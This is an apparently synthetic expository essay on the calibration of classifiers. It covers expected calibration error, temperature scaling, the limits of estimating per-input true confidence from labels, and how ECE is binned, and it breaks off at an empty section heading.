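# Minimising expected calibration error when the true confidence of each prediction is unknown

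## Confidence scores, recalibration and the proposal to minimise ECE

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how closely a classifier's confidence agrees with how often its predictions are right, averaged over many predictions. For some uses the worst errors matter more than the average, since a single confident mistake can do serious harm. In *Improving Classifier Confidence using Lossy Label-Invariant Transformations*, Jang, Lee and Weimer (2020) wanted to make the worst error small, but held that it cannot be measured with existing datasets and proposed to minimise ECE instead. They describe the proposal in only a few sentences. Judging it requires knowing what a classifier's confidence is, how people correct it after training, and which losses they use.

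### Classifiers and their confidence

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as an email, and assigns a probability to each label on a fixed list. The label with the highest probability is the prediction, and its probability is the prediction's confidence, written p, or p(x) for a particular input x. An email filter that gives a message probability 0.9 of being spam and 0.1 of being legitimate predicts "spam" with confidence 0.9.

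It is not obvious what would make 0.9 the right confidence for a single message, since the message either is spam or is not, and 0.9 is compatible with both. Confidence is therefore usually checked over many predictions that share the same value. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, of which one expects 80 to be correct. If the email filter marks 100 messages as spam with confidence 0.8 and 80 of them are spam, its confidence matches its accuracy at that level. If only 60 are spam, the filter is overconfident by 0.2 at that level.

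The level accuracy, c(p), is the share of correct predictions among all those with confidence p. A classifier is calibrated when c(p) = p for every p. Guo and colleagues add that no practical classifier is perfectly calibrated, and that nobody could verify perfect calibration from a finite sample, because confidence varies continuously and few predictions share exactly the same value.

Calibration is different from accuracy. If 70 per cent of incoming mail is spam, a filter that labels every message "spam" with confidence 0.7 is calibrated but useless for sorting mail.

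Confidence matters most when a person or another system uses it to decide how much to rely on a prediction. Guo and colleagues give two examples. A self-driving car should rely more on its other sensors when its pedestrian-detection network has low confidence, and a doctor should take over when an automated diagnosis has low confidence. Neither safeguard works if the prediction is wrong but the confidence is high. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) observe in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that a model that is 95 per cent confident in the wrong class may go unquestioned, whereas a report of high uncertainty gives someone the chance to step in.

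Much of the current interest in calibration stems from a comparison by Guo and colleagues on CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour photographs in 100 classes. The average confidence of LeNet, a five-layer network designed in the 1990s, was close to its accuracy. A 110-layer ResNet, a later design, was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. Greater depth, greater width and weaker regularisation (the restraints that keep a network from fitting its training data too closely) were all associated with worse calibration, though Guo and colleagues did not claim that these factors caused it.

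### Log loss, the Brier score and proper losses

A loss is a number that grows as a prediction gets worse. Training a classifier means adjusting it until its average loss on the training data is small. Most methods of correcting confidence also reduce an average loss, but on a smaller scale.

Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gave to the correct label. It is about 0.11 if the email filter gave the correct label a probability of 0.9, and about 2.30 if it gave only 0.1. The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probability of an event and its outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. With more than two labels, the Brier score is the sum of the squared differences over all labels.

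A loss is proper if its expected value is lowest when the stated probability is the true one, and strictly proper if every other probability has a higher expected loss. Log loss and the Brier score are both strictly proper. The idea comes from weather forecasting, and Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace it to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play".

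A short calculation shows what the definition excludes. Let an event have true probability q and let the forecast be p. The expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Only the first term on the right depends on the forecast, and it is zero exactly when p = q. If the loss were the absolute difference instead of the squared difference, the expected loss at q = 0.8 would be 0.8(1 − p) + 0.2p = 0.8 − 0.6p, which is lowest at p = 1. A forecaster who minimised it would claim certainty about an event that fails to happen one time in five. Log loss, like squared error, penalises this overconfidence. When q = 0.8, the expected log loss is 0.50 for a forecast of 0.8 and 0.64 for a forecast of 0.95.

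Either score can be computed for a given case from the outcome, without knowing q, and over many cases the average loss still favours the true probability. Proper losses can therefore be used to fit probabilities to data that contain only outcomes. However, Waghmare and Ziegel point out that two proper losses can rank a pair of imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data, so the choice of loss matters whenever no candidate is exactly right.

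### Post-hoc recalibration and temperature scaling

Post-hoc recalibration corrects the confidence of a trained classifier without changing the classifier itself. A second, much simpler function, the recalibration map, takes the classifier's output and returns adjusted probabilities. Jang and colleagues contrast this with two more demanding approaches: retraining the network, which takes time and may change its accuracy, and Bayesian methods, which compute a distribution over many possible models and run into computational limits.

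Fitting the map requires a calibration set of labelled data held out from training. The training data are unsuitable because a large network can learn to classify nearly all of them correctly, so very high confidence looks justified on those data but not on others. Guo and colleagues held out 5,000 images for CIFAR-100 and 25,000 for ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes. They assumed that the training, calibration and test data all come from the same distribution. If they don't, a map that works on the calibration set may not work in use.

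The best-known recalibration map is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues brought into the calibration of neural networks. Just before it produces probabilities, a network computes one real number for each label, called a logit. A standard function, the softmax, then takes the exponential of every logit and divides each result by their sum. Temperature scaling divides the logits by a single positive number T, the temperature, before this step:

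new probability of label k = exp(zₖ / T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T),

where zₖ is the logit of label k and the sum runs over all labels. The new confidence is the largest of these probabilities. One chooses the T that gives the lowest average log loss on the calibration set. At T = 1 nothing changes. A higher T pulls the probabilities towards one another, and a T below 1 pushes them apart until, near zero, the predicted label takes all the probability.

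If the email filter from the earlier example produces logits of 2.2 for "spam" and 0 for "legitimate", the softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10. With T = 2, the logits become 1.1 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) gives an equivalent method for cases where only the probabilities are available, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. For T = 2, this means taking square roots, so odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1. A confidence of 0.99 falls to 0.91, and one of 0.60 falls to 0.55.

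When there are more than two labels, the correction also depends on the other probabilities. If the filter also had a label for newsletters and gave a message probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, T = 2 would lower its confidence to 0.68 instead of 0.75. Two messages with identical logits always receive the same correction, even if the filter's confidence is badly wrong on one and about right on the other.

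Temperature scaling divides the logits by a positive number, which preserves their order, so the predictions and accuracy stay the same. Matrix scaling is more flexible but can change predictions. It lets every new logit depend on all the old ones, which takes 10,100 parameters for 100 labels, so it can overfit a small calibration set. On the 110-layer network and CIFAR-100, Guo and colleagues measured an ECE of 16.5 per cent before recalibration, 1.3 per cent after temperature scaling and 25.5 per cent after matrix scaling. Mattei and Loureiro have since proved that temperature scaling is the only map linear in the logits that never changes a prediction, so a more flexible map must be non-linear to guarantee the same accuracy.

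Networks usually train on log loss already, and log loss is proper, so it is odd that a second fit to the same loss should be necessary. Guo and colleagues found part of the explanation in their training curves. Late in training, one network's log loss on test images got worse while its classification error kept falling, from 29 to 27 per cent. The network's probabilities were overfitting even as its predictions improved. A map with one parameter has little capacity to overfit in this way. Mattei and Loureiro accept this as the classical explanation but think the full explanation is more complicated, since in some theoretical models calibration first worsens and then improves as the number of parameters grows.

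Fitting T is easy unless the classifier makes no mistakes on the calibration set. In that case, log loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, so the fit drives every confidence to 1. This can happen by luck when the calibration set is small, and recalibration then makes overconfidence worse. Mattei and Loureiro mention forbidding values of T below 1 as a simple guard.

Mattei and Loureiro describe an alternative to minimising log loss, which is to choose the T at which average confidence on the calibration set equals accuracy there. They report that it competes well with log loss. Even a recalibration map with a single parameter therefore requires a choice of criterion. Temperature scaling remains in wide use. The scikit-learn library now includes it, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still calls it the simplest and most effective post-hoc method.

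### The argument for minimising ECE

Jang and colleagues started from a complaint about methods of this kind. Post-hoc recalibration improves confidence on average, they wrote, but poorly calibrated examples remain, and this is a problem for self-driving cars, autopilots and medical systems. Their own method, ReCal, fits separate temperatures to different groups of inputs. Before describing it they had to say what it should minimise, and their reasoning comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

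1. The aim is a small worst-case confidence error.
2. To measure that error, one needs ground-truth confidence values, which give the confidence that the classifier should have had.
3. Existing datasets contain only class labels.
4. Class labels are enough to compute ECE, and ECE is what other researchers minimise.
5. Therefore one should minimise ECE instead, with a recalibration map that leaves accuracy unchanged.

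The paper does not number these steps and fits most of them into two sentences, which describe the worst case as "impossible to quantify" and ECE "as a surrogate". In the section on experiments, the worst-case error is again the main goal and ECE is the main measure of success. Jang, Lee and Weimer (2021) kept the passage word for word when they published the paper at AISTATS, a conference on artificial intelligence and statistics.

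Neither version of the paper formally defines the worst-case confidence error, and the wording allows two readings. References to poorly calibrated examples and to the difficulty of evaluating an individual sample's confidence suggest that the error is the largest gap, on any single input, between the confidence and the probability that this particular prediction is correct. But the paper's formal definition of a calibrated classifier compares confidence with accuracy over all predictions that share a confidence value, which suggests the largest gap at any one value. Guo and colleagues had already published a definition of the second kind, the maximum deviation between confidence and accuracy over all confidence values p, and had estimated it from class labels.

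The argument also requires ECE and the worst-case error to usually fall together, because a surrogate is useful only if improving it tends to improve the thing it stands for. The paper never states this link explicitly. The closest it comes to giving a reason is a remark that earlier methods that use altered copies of an input improve average calibration in a way "consistent with a reduced number of poorly calibrated samples".

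Step 1, that the worst case is the right aim, depends on what people use confidence for, and the arguments for and against ECE as an objective have to account for those uses. Steps 2 and 3, that measuring the worst case requires ground-truth confidence and that class labels alone therefore cannot reveal it, depend on which of the two gaps is meant. The gap has to be specified first because the rest of the argument depends on it.

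Whether labels are enough to compute ECE (4) depends on how close an estimate from a finite sample comes to the true value, so the definition of ECE, the estimate's bias and attempts to correct that bias all matter. The claim that others minimise ECE needs checking against what recalibration methods actually optimise. Guo and colleagues, for example, fitted T by minimising log loss and used ECE to judge the result. Testing the conclusion (5) requires establishing what a low ECE implies about the largest errors, and whether another method can limit those errors directly.

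## Worst-case confidence error and why labels do not reveal it

Both readings of the worst-case confidence error, by input and by confidence value, can be stated exactly. Let ŷ(x) be the label that a classifier predicts for input x, and let Y be the correct label. The true confidence is

η(x) = P(Y = ŷ(x) | X = x),

the probability that the prediction is right given everything in the input. The pointwise error on x is |p(x) − η(x)|, and the worst pointwise error is its largest value over all inputs that can occur. In the same notation, the level accuracy is

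c(p) = P(Y = ŷ(X) | p(X) = p).

The level error at p is |p − c(p)|, and the worst level error is its largest value over all the confidence values the classifier gives. Neither the worst level error nor the worst-case confidence error depends on how often an error occurs, so an error that affects one input in a million counts as much as an error of the same size on half of all inputs.

Because c(p) is the average of η(x) over the inputs that receive confidence p, the worst level error never exceeds the worst pointwise error. It can be much smaller, because errors in opposite directions cancel in the average.

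### Errors that cancel at one confidence value

Suppose the email filter gives confidence 0.8 on every message. Half the messages come from known advertisers, and the filter is always right about these. The other half come from unknown senders, and it is right about these with probability 0.6. The level accuracy at 0.8 is 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, so the level error is 0, but the pointwise error is 0.2 on every message.

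Although the filter is perfectly calibrated, a user who wants to act only on predictions with at least a 75 per cent chance of being right would act on all of them, which would be a mistake for half the messages.

Class labels are enough to discover the problem here, since we can sort the messages by sender and compute the accuracy of each half. The same holds for any group we can identify without looking at the labels. Jang and colleagues use this in ReCal. They zoomed out of ImageNet photographs and sorted them into four groups by whether the network's prediction changed and whether its confidence rose. For about 80 per cent of the zoom settings, the images whose prediction stayed the same and whose confidence did not rise had the lowest ECE. They could measure these differences between groups using ordinary class labels, without knowing the true confidence for any image.

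### Two worlds with the same data

The problem arises when nobody can recognise the group. A classifier that gives confidence 0.7 on every input might operate in either of two worlds. In the chance world, each prediction is right with probability 0.7, independently of the others. In the fixed world, the classifier is always right on 70 per cent of inputs and always wrong on the rest, and nothing visible distinguishes the two kinds of input.

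If each input appears only once, about 70 per cent of the predictions in a dataset from either world are correct, with no pattern in which ones, so no statistical test can tell the two worlds apart. The level error is 0 in both worlds, but the worst pointwise error is 0 in the chance world and 0.7 in the fixed world, where the classifier gives confidence 0.7 to some predictions that are certain to be wrong. Any estimate of the worst pointwise error from such data has the same distribution in both worlds, so its expected error must be at least 0.35 in one of them.

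Repeated inputs would distinguish the fixed world from the chance world if each repeat came with a fresh label rather than a copy of the old one. In the fixed world, two predictions on the same input are always both right or both wrong. In the chance world, this happens with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, so it would happen for all of ten such pairs, each on a different input, less than one time in 200.

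Labels can show that the worst pointwise error is large, even when inputs never repeat. If predictions with confidence 0.9 are right only 60 per cent of the time, some of those inputs must have a true confidence of 0.6 or less, so the worst pointwise error is at least 0.3. Labels cannot show that the error is small, because a fixed world, in which each input has only one possible label, could always produce the same accuracy at each confidence level.

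### Barber's theorem

Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, proved a general result of this kind about the probability that a binary outcome Y equals 1 given the input x. If Y = 1 means that the prediction is correct, this probability is η(x).

The theorem covers any distribution-free procedure that takes n labelled examples and returns an interval for the probability at a new input. Distribution-free means that the intervals contain the true probability with a chosen frequency, say 90 per cent, whatever distribution produced the data. Barber shows that if no single input has positive probability, so that inputs never repeat exactly, the interval must also contain the outcome at least 90 per cent of the time. Since the outcome is either 0 or 1, the interval must usually include one of those two values.

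The argument is similar to the one about the two worlds. Any distribution can be replaced with one in which a single random draw has fixed the outcome of every input in advance, with probability η(x) of a correct prediction. In the new distribution, the true probability equals the outcome, 0 or 1, so a valid interval must contain the outcome. Because the data look the same under both distributions, the procedure's interval must contain the outcome under the original distribution too.

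Barber also gives the minimum average length of such an interval. If η(x) has the same value t everywhere, with t at most one half, and the interval may miss with frequency α smaller than t, the average length is at least

1 − α / (2t).

For t above one half, 1 − t replaces t. In the chance world, with η(x) = 0.7 and α = 0.1, the bound is 1 − 0.1/0.6, or about 0.83. An interval that covers 83 per cent of the possible range barely constrains the true confidence. The bound does not depend on the number of examples, so more data would not shorten the interval.

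This result concerns an interval that only has to succeed on average over new inputs and may fail on one in ten. A guarantee about the worst pointwise error would be even harder to achieve because it would have to hold on every input.

The theorem rules out short intervals with a guarantee that needs no assumptions, but it does not rule out good estimates of η(x). The usual assumption is smoothness, which means that similar inputs have similar true confidence, so the labels of nearby inputs can be used in place of repeated labels for the same input. Barber notes that if η(x) changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between inputs, the average error of a nearest-neighbour estimate shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(2 + d)), where n is the number of examples and d is the number of dimensions. For 50,000 examples and two dimensions, this factor is 0.07. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels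 has 3,072 dimensions, and the factor is then 0.996, which is hardly any improvement. If the images vary along far fewer dimensions, the rate may depend on that smaller number instead. But the labels cannot confirm that η(x) is smooth, because the same labels could come from the chance world, where it is perfectly smooth, or the fixed one, where it is highly irregular.

Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, studied how much inputs must repeat for the interval to shrink. They define the effective support size, M, as the number of distinct inputs needed to make up most of the distribution. If M is much larger than n², a sample of n almost never contains the same input twice, and the interval cannot shrink. If M is much smaller than n², the interval can shrink, and its shortest possible length is proportional to M^(1/4) / n^(1/2). With a million equally likely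 inputs and 10,000 examples, about 99 per cent of the inputs never appear, but about 50 pairs of examples share an input, so the data carry some information about η(x).

Lee and Barber's procedure starts from a guess at the true probability of every input. Wherever an input has occurred more than once, it compares the guess with the observed frequency and subtracts the part of the difference that chance would explain. Pooled over all the repeats, the result measures how far off the guess is on average. The procedure then puts an interval of the same width around every guess, trimmed to lie between 0 and 1. Even with repeated inputs, only the average pointwise error can be measured, so the guess can be far off for a few inputs within the share where the interval is allowed to miss the true probability.

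The level error is a milder case because c(p) depends on one number instead of a whole image. When confidence varies continuously, its values do not repeat either. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) explains that no estimator of the population ECE is then reliable for every distribution. But a recalibration map can output just a few distinct confidence values, each shared by many inputs, which makes guarantees on the level error possible.

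Jang and colleagues' claim that the worst case is impossible to quantify holds only for the pointwise error, and only in the sense that labels cannot give a useful upper limit on it without further assumptions. If they meant the level error, labels are the natural way to measure it.

### A stronger claim that fails

In the preprint *Disproving the Feasibility of Learned Confidence Calibration Under Binary Supervision*, Nair and Sinaga (2025) claim that no algorithm can learn good confidence estimates from feedback that records only whether each prediction was right. According to their informal theorem, when there are more than two levels of true confidence, the learned confidence cannot have both an ECE below 0.1 and a standard deviation above 0.15.

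A simple case contradicts this. Suppose there are three equally common kinds of input that anyone can tell apart, and the classifier is right on them with probability 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. If we collect 1,000 labels for each kind and use the observed accuracy as the confidence, each value will typically be within about 0.02 of the true probability. The ECE is then far below 0.1, and the standard deviation of the confidence is about 0.16.

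The proof goes wrong in at least two places. First, Nair and Sinaga observe that a right-or-wrong label carries at most one bit of information, too little to identify one of several confidence levels. But that limit applies to a single label, and a thousand labels can carry up to a thousand bits, which is why repeated tosses reveal a coin's bias. Second, they argue that training drives the confidence of all correct predictions to the same value, because each correct prediction raises its own confidence towards 1. This ignores the wrong predictions on similar inputs, which lower that confidence. The collapse they derive is also hard to reconcile with their own lemma that the true probability minimises the expected Brier loss. Learning η(x) is difficult because inputs do not repeat, rather than because each label is binary.

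### The reference class objection

So far we have treated η(x) as a fact that labels do not reveal, but philosophers of probability have long doubted whether a single case has one true probability. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) illustrates the doubt with a forecast of whether a woman named Alice will die within the next 12 months. One could look up the death rate in a group she belongs to, but she belongs to many groups whose rates may differ, which is known as the reference class problem.

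The true confidence of a classifier has the same ambiguity. Suppose the filter's prediction is right 80 per cent of the time among messages with a certain text, and 95 per cent of the time among those that also come from a certain sender. A confidence of 0.8 from the same filter then has a pointwise error of 0 if x is the text alone and 0.15 if x also includes the sender.

Taken far enough, the objection changes the target. A clear photograph of a dog leaves nothing about its label to chance. If the input fixes the label, η(x) is 1 when the prediction is right and 0 when it is wrong. The pointwise error is then 1 − p(x) on correct predictions and p(x) on mistakes, and it can be calculated exactly from the class label for every labelled input. For a two-label filter that makes any mistakes, the worst pointwise error is the confidence of its most confident mistake. Jang and colleagues' premise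 that class labels lack the ground truth would then be false.

But minimising the worst pointwise error is a poor target for recalibration, because only a classifier that can distinguish its mistakes from its correct predictions can make that error small. In the fixed world, nothing can distinguish them. The constant confidence with the smallest worst pointwise error there is 0.5, which is off by 0.5 on every input, whereas 0.7 is off by 0.7 on the mistakes. A user who trusted the 0.5 would underrate predictions that are right 70 per cent of the time. Minimising the worst pointwise error can therefore make a well-calibrated classifier miscalibrated.

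Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, accepts that individual probabilities depend on a choice but denies that this is a defect. On this view, every probability comes from a prediction method, which reduces the situation to a limited description and turns that description into a number. For example, the actress Angelina Jolie's doctors estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87 per cent, presumably from data on women with the same genetic mutation. Höltgen thinks it was reasonable to treat this as her own risk, as long as one remembers that another description could have given another figure. Even the probabilities of a roulette wheel depend on the prediction method. In the 1960s Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted the wheel better than the standard odds do, and used it in casinos.

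The pointwise error is meaningful because η(x) is a definite quantity once someone has specified what x contains, such as the exact pixels that the network receives. The level accuracy c(p) also depends on a choice of description, and a very coarse one, since it groups inputs only by the confidence they received. Anyone who rejects η(x) because it depends on a reference class would have to reject c(p) for the same reason.

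This does not make every choice equally good. Höltgen advises picking a method that is calibrated on the sets of cases one cares about, which for the email filter might mean each kind of sender separately. This advice is hardest to follow where the worst case matters most. Höltgen concedes that someone who makes only a few grave decisions, such as choosing a cancer treatment, cannot count on calibration over so small a set.

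*Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) applies the objection to calibration itself. If there were a general method for finding the right reference class for each person, we could use it to get that person's probability directly, and a guarantee of calibration within groups would add nothing. Without such a method, it is unclear what a calibrated score means for the individual. Calibration can still be useful to someone who acts on many scores, because what matters to them is the frequency over all those cases. But a "worst-case confidence error" has no definite value unless its author states what the true confidence is conditional on, and Jang and colleagues do not state this.

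### Several human labels for each item

Some datasets do have many labels for the same input. *Human Uncertainty Makes Classification More Robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) introduced CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 human labels for each of the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a ten-class relative of CIFAR-100. Networks trained on the full spread of answers did better on unfamiliar images than networks trained on a single label per image. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) introduced ChaosNLI, which has 100 labels for each of 4,645 items, most of which ask whether one sentence follows from another. The models tested were nearly perfect on items where people agreed, but barely better than guessing on those where people disagreed most.

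The share of people who choose a label estimates the probability that a randomly chosen annotator would choose it. When opinion is evenly split, the standard error of that share is 0.07 with 50 labels and 0.05 with 100. The share is a usable target, but it is not the chance that the prediction is right. If 60 of 100 people call a blurred photograph a cat, 40 call it a dog, and the animal was in fact a cat, the prediction "cat" is certain to be right but has a 60 per cent chance of matching the next annotator. Some of the sentences in ChaosNLI may have no answer beyond what people judge, and the spread of opinion is then reasonable to predict. A medical scan is different because the patient either has the disease or does not.

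Annotators can also share a bias. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) analyses how this affects calibration. Suppose each annotator reports a disease in 80 per cent of the patients who have it and in 10 per cent of those who do not. Among patients to whom a calibrated model assigns a 70 per cent probability of disease, annotators will report it in 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 59 per cent of cases. The model therefore looks overconfident by 11 percentage points, and recalibrating it to the annotators' labels would introduce an error of that size. Averaging the labels of more annotators with the same error rates still gives 59 per cent. Hanada and Futami show that a majority vote need not remove the bias either.

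If the two error rates are known, the bias can be removed by subtracting 0.10 from the reported share and dividing the result by 0.80 − 0.10, which turns 0.59 back into 0.70. Hanada and Futami estimate the rates from the pattern of agreement between annotators. They assume that annotators err independently given the true label, and that annotators' error rates do not vary with the model's score. The second assumption is doubtful when the same unclear scans confuse both people and models. The correction recovers the accuracy at a given score, which is relevant to the level error but does not change the pointwise error.

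### Repeated answers from a language model

A language model usually generates words partly at random, so it can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. An experimenter can repeat the question as often as needed. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) drew 100 answers to each question from three models and used the share of correct answers as the target for the model's confidence on that question. The questions came from seven datasets covering factual knowledge, mathematics and exams.

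A single answer was a poor guide to this share. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, the questions one model got wrong on a single try had shares of correct answers ranging from 0 to 1. On average, the squared error against a single answer exceeds the squared error against the true share q by q(1 − q), the same term that appears in the expected Brier score.

Yang and colleagues used these targets to measure how far each model's stated confidence was from the target on each question. They asked each model for the probability that it would answer a question correctly. On SimpleQA, another set of factual questions, Qwen3-8B had a mean squared error of 0.47, which corresponds to a typical gap of nearly 0.7. Confidence drawn at random between 0 and 1 would have had an error of 0.31. A simple linear function of the model's internal activations, fitted to targets of the same kind, had an error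 of 0.03. They could not have measured the error on each question with an ordinary dataset that has one answer per question.

This probability comes from the model's own randomness, since the correct answer to the question is fixed. If the model always chose its most likely next word, every share of correct answers would be 0 or 1. Yang and colleagues note that a standard image classifier always gives the same prediction for the same image, so its expected accuracy on that image is 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 if it is not. Repeated sampling therefore does not solve the problem for the classifiers that Jang and colleagues studied.

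Even for language models, comparing confidence with the success rate over repeated attempts suits only some purposes. It suits a company deciding how many attempts to pay for, which needs to know how often the model solves the question. For someone who wants to know whether a particular answer is right, Yang and colleagues recommend the ordinary comparison with single answers. Whether to condition on the question alone or on the question and the answer together is again a choice of reference class.

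### Simulated labels and the limits of any sample

Experimenters know the true confidence exactly only when they generate the labels themselves. They can invent a rule that gives each input a probability for every label, draw labels from it, train a classifier on them and compare the classifier's confidence with the rule's probabilities. Semi-synthetic benchmarks do this with real inputs and partly simulated labels. The comparison measures the error at each input precisely, but only for the invented rule. If the rule is smooth, the test will favour methods that rely on smoothness. The test also will not include a world with fixed labels and unrecognisable mistakes unless the experimenter builds one in.

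A simulation also allows a search for the worst input, because its rule gives a target for every input. Human labels and repeated answers give targets only for the items in a sample, and noise in those targets can inflate the largest gap between confidence and target. With 100 answers per question, a share near one half has a standard error of 0.05. Even if a model's confidence were exactly right on 500 such questions, chance alone would produce a largest gap of roughly 0.15.

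Perfect targets would remove that noise but not the uncertainty about inputs outside the sample. If the pointwise error were below 0.1 on all of 10,000 randomly chosen inputs, one could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the error exceeds 0.1 on fewer than about 3 inputs in 10,000. A system that makes a million predictions a day could still make up to about 300 with errors above 0.1, and the sample would put no limit on how large those errors were.

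## How ECE is defined and binned

Jang and colleagues' fourth premise was that class labels are enough to compute ECE. Whether this is true depends on which ECE they meant, because researchers use the name for three quantities: an average over every confidence value a classifier can give, a coarser average over a few ranges of confidence, and an estimate of the coarser average from a sample.

### Population, binned and estimated ECE

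The population ECE is the average level error over the whole data distribution:

population ECE = E[ |p(X) − c(p(X))| ].

The population ECE weights each confidence value by how often the classifier gives it. If this ECE is zero, the level accuracy c(p) equals p for practically every prediction, so the classifier is calibrated. The population ECE is hard to estimate from a dataset because it depends on c(p), and few predictions share exactly the same confidence.

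The usual remedy is to pool similar values. An analyst divides the range from 0 to 1 into M intervals, called bins. Let wₘ be the probability that a prediction's confidence falls in bin m, aₘ the accuracy of the predictions in that bin, and p̄ₘ their mean confidence. Then

binned ECE = Σₘ wₘ |aₘ − p̄ₘ|.

Binning replaces the level errors inside a bin with a single gap between the bin's accuracy and its mean confidence, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose half the messages in the bin from 0.8 to 0.9 have a confidence of 0.82 and the other half 0.88. The email filter correctly classifies 92 per cent of the messages at 0.82 and 78 per cent of those at 0.88. The level error is 0.10 at both values, but the bin's accuracy and mean confidence are both 0.85, so the gap is 0.

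Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that the binned ECE never exceeds the population ECE and can be far lower. For any fixed set of bins and any model whose output varies continuously from 0 to 1, they construct a distribution with a binned error of 0 and a population error of at least 0.49. Assuming that c(p) changes slowly would exclude such cases, but they note that nobody can verify this assumption in practice.

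The last step replaces probabilities with frequencies in a sample. If nₘ of n labelled predictions fall in bin m, with observed accuracy accₘ and mean confidence confₘ, then

estimated ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) |accₘ − confₘ|.

Guo and colleagues call this formula ECE, and researchers usually report its value. With fixed bins, more data bring that value closer to the binned ECE, which may still be well below the population ECE. Guo and colleagues justify the formula as an approximation to the population ECE by treating the gap in a bin as the level error at a single confidence value. This works only if the level error varies little within the bin. A finite sample also adds bias, which the next section covers.

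Class labels are therefore enough to compute the estimated ECE, but they determine the population ECE only under further assumptions.

Papers often use the name ECE for both the population quantity and its sample estimate, which makes the difference easy to miss. *Local Calibration* (2021), for example, describes ECE in its background section as an average over the whole domain, then gives the sample formula under the same name. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) calls the sample version "estimated calibration error", which has the same initials. In *Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions*, Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022) also read the E as "estimated" or "empirical", but they weight each bin by its width instead of its share of the predictions, so a bin with 10 predictions counts as much as an equally wide bin with 50.

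### An example with 100 predictions

Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions, which fall into three bins.

| Predictions | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.50 × 0.05 = 0.025 |
| 40 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.040 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.025 |

The estimated ECE is the sum of the last column, 0.09. The maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest gap in any bin,

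MCE = maxₘ |accₘ − confₘ|,

which is 0.25 here. A root-mean-square version averages the squared gaps with the same weights and takes the square root: √(0.5 × 0.05² + 0.4 × 0.10² + 0.1 × 0.25²) ≈ 0.107.

Merging the last two bins gives a bin of 50 predictions with a mean confidence of 0.71 and an accuracy of 0.68, so its gap is 0.03. ECE falls to 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.04 and MCE to 0.05, although no prediction has changed.

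Merging two bins can lower ECE because overconfidence in one can offset underconfidence in the other. Of 40 predictions with confidence 0.75, 26 were correct, 4 fewer than the 30 expected. Of 10 predictions with confidence 0.55, 8 were correct, 2.5 more than the 5.5 expected. Separate bins give a total discrepancy of 6.5 predictions, while a single bin gives 1.5 because the shortfall and surplus partly cancel.

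### From weather forecasts to neural networks

Meteorologists compared stated probabilities with observed frequencies long before machine-learning researchers did, partly because they had the data. The US National Weather Service began issuing rain probabilities nationwide in 1965, and *Probability forecasting in meteorology* describes the field as unique in having very large sets of forecasts evaluated in detail.

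Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, split the Brier score into three terms, which combine as

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the weighted average of the squared gaps between forecast and frequency. Resolution measures how much the frequencies differ between groups of forecasts, and uncertainty depends only on how common the event is overall. If every prediction in the example has the mean confidence of its bin, the Brier score for whether predictions are correct is 0.0115 − 0.0139 + 0.1659 = 0.1635. The reliability term is 0.0115, and its square root is the example's root-mean-square error of 0.107.

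Forecasters also used the reliability diagram, which plots observed frequency against stated probability. A calibrated forecaster's points lie along the diagonal. Machine-learning papers that use the diagram usually cite DeGroot and Fienberg's 1983 work on comparing forecasters. ECE reduces the diagram to a single number by averaging the distances from the diagonal. It also takes into account how many predictions each bin contains, which, as Guo and colleagues point out, the diagram does not show.

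*Binary Classifier Calibration* (Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht, 2014) introduced ECE and MCE as measures for two-label problems, but researchers usually credit the same group's 2015 conference paper, *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning*. Both papers used ten bins and compared the predicted probability of the positive label, such as "diseased", with the share of positive cases.

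Guo and colleagues changed the inputs to the formula by comparing the confidence of the predicted label with accuracy, which works for any number of labels. They used 15 bins of equal width. ECE was their main measure of calibration, and others adopted their settings along with it. The *Calibration Error* function in the TorchMetrics software library uses 15 equal-width bins and absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy by default. *Analysis of the first genetic engineering attribution challenge* used the same bins to evaluate programs that guess which laboratory designed a piece of DNA.

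### Where to put the bins, and how many to use

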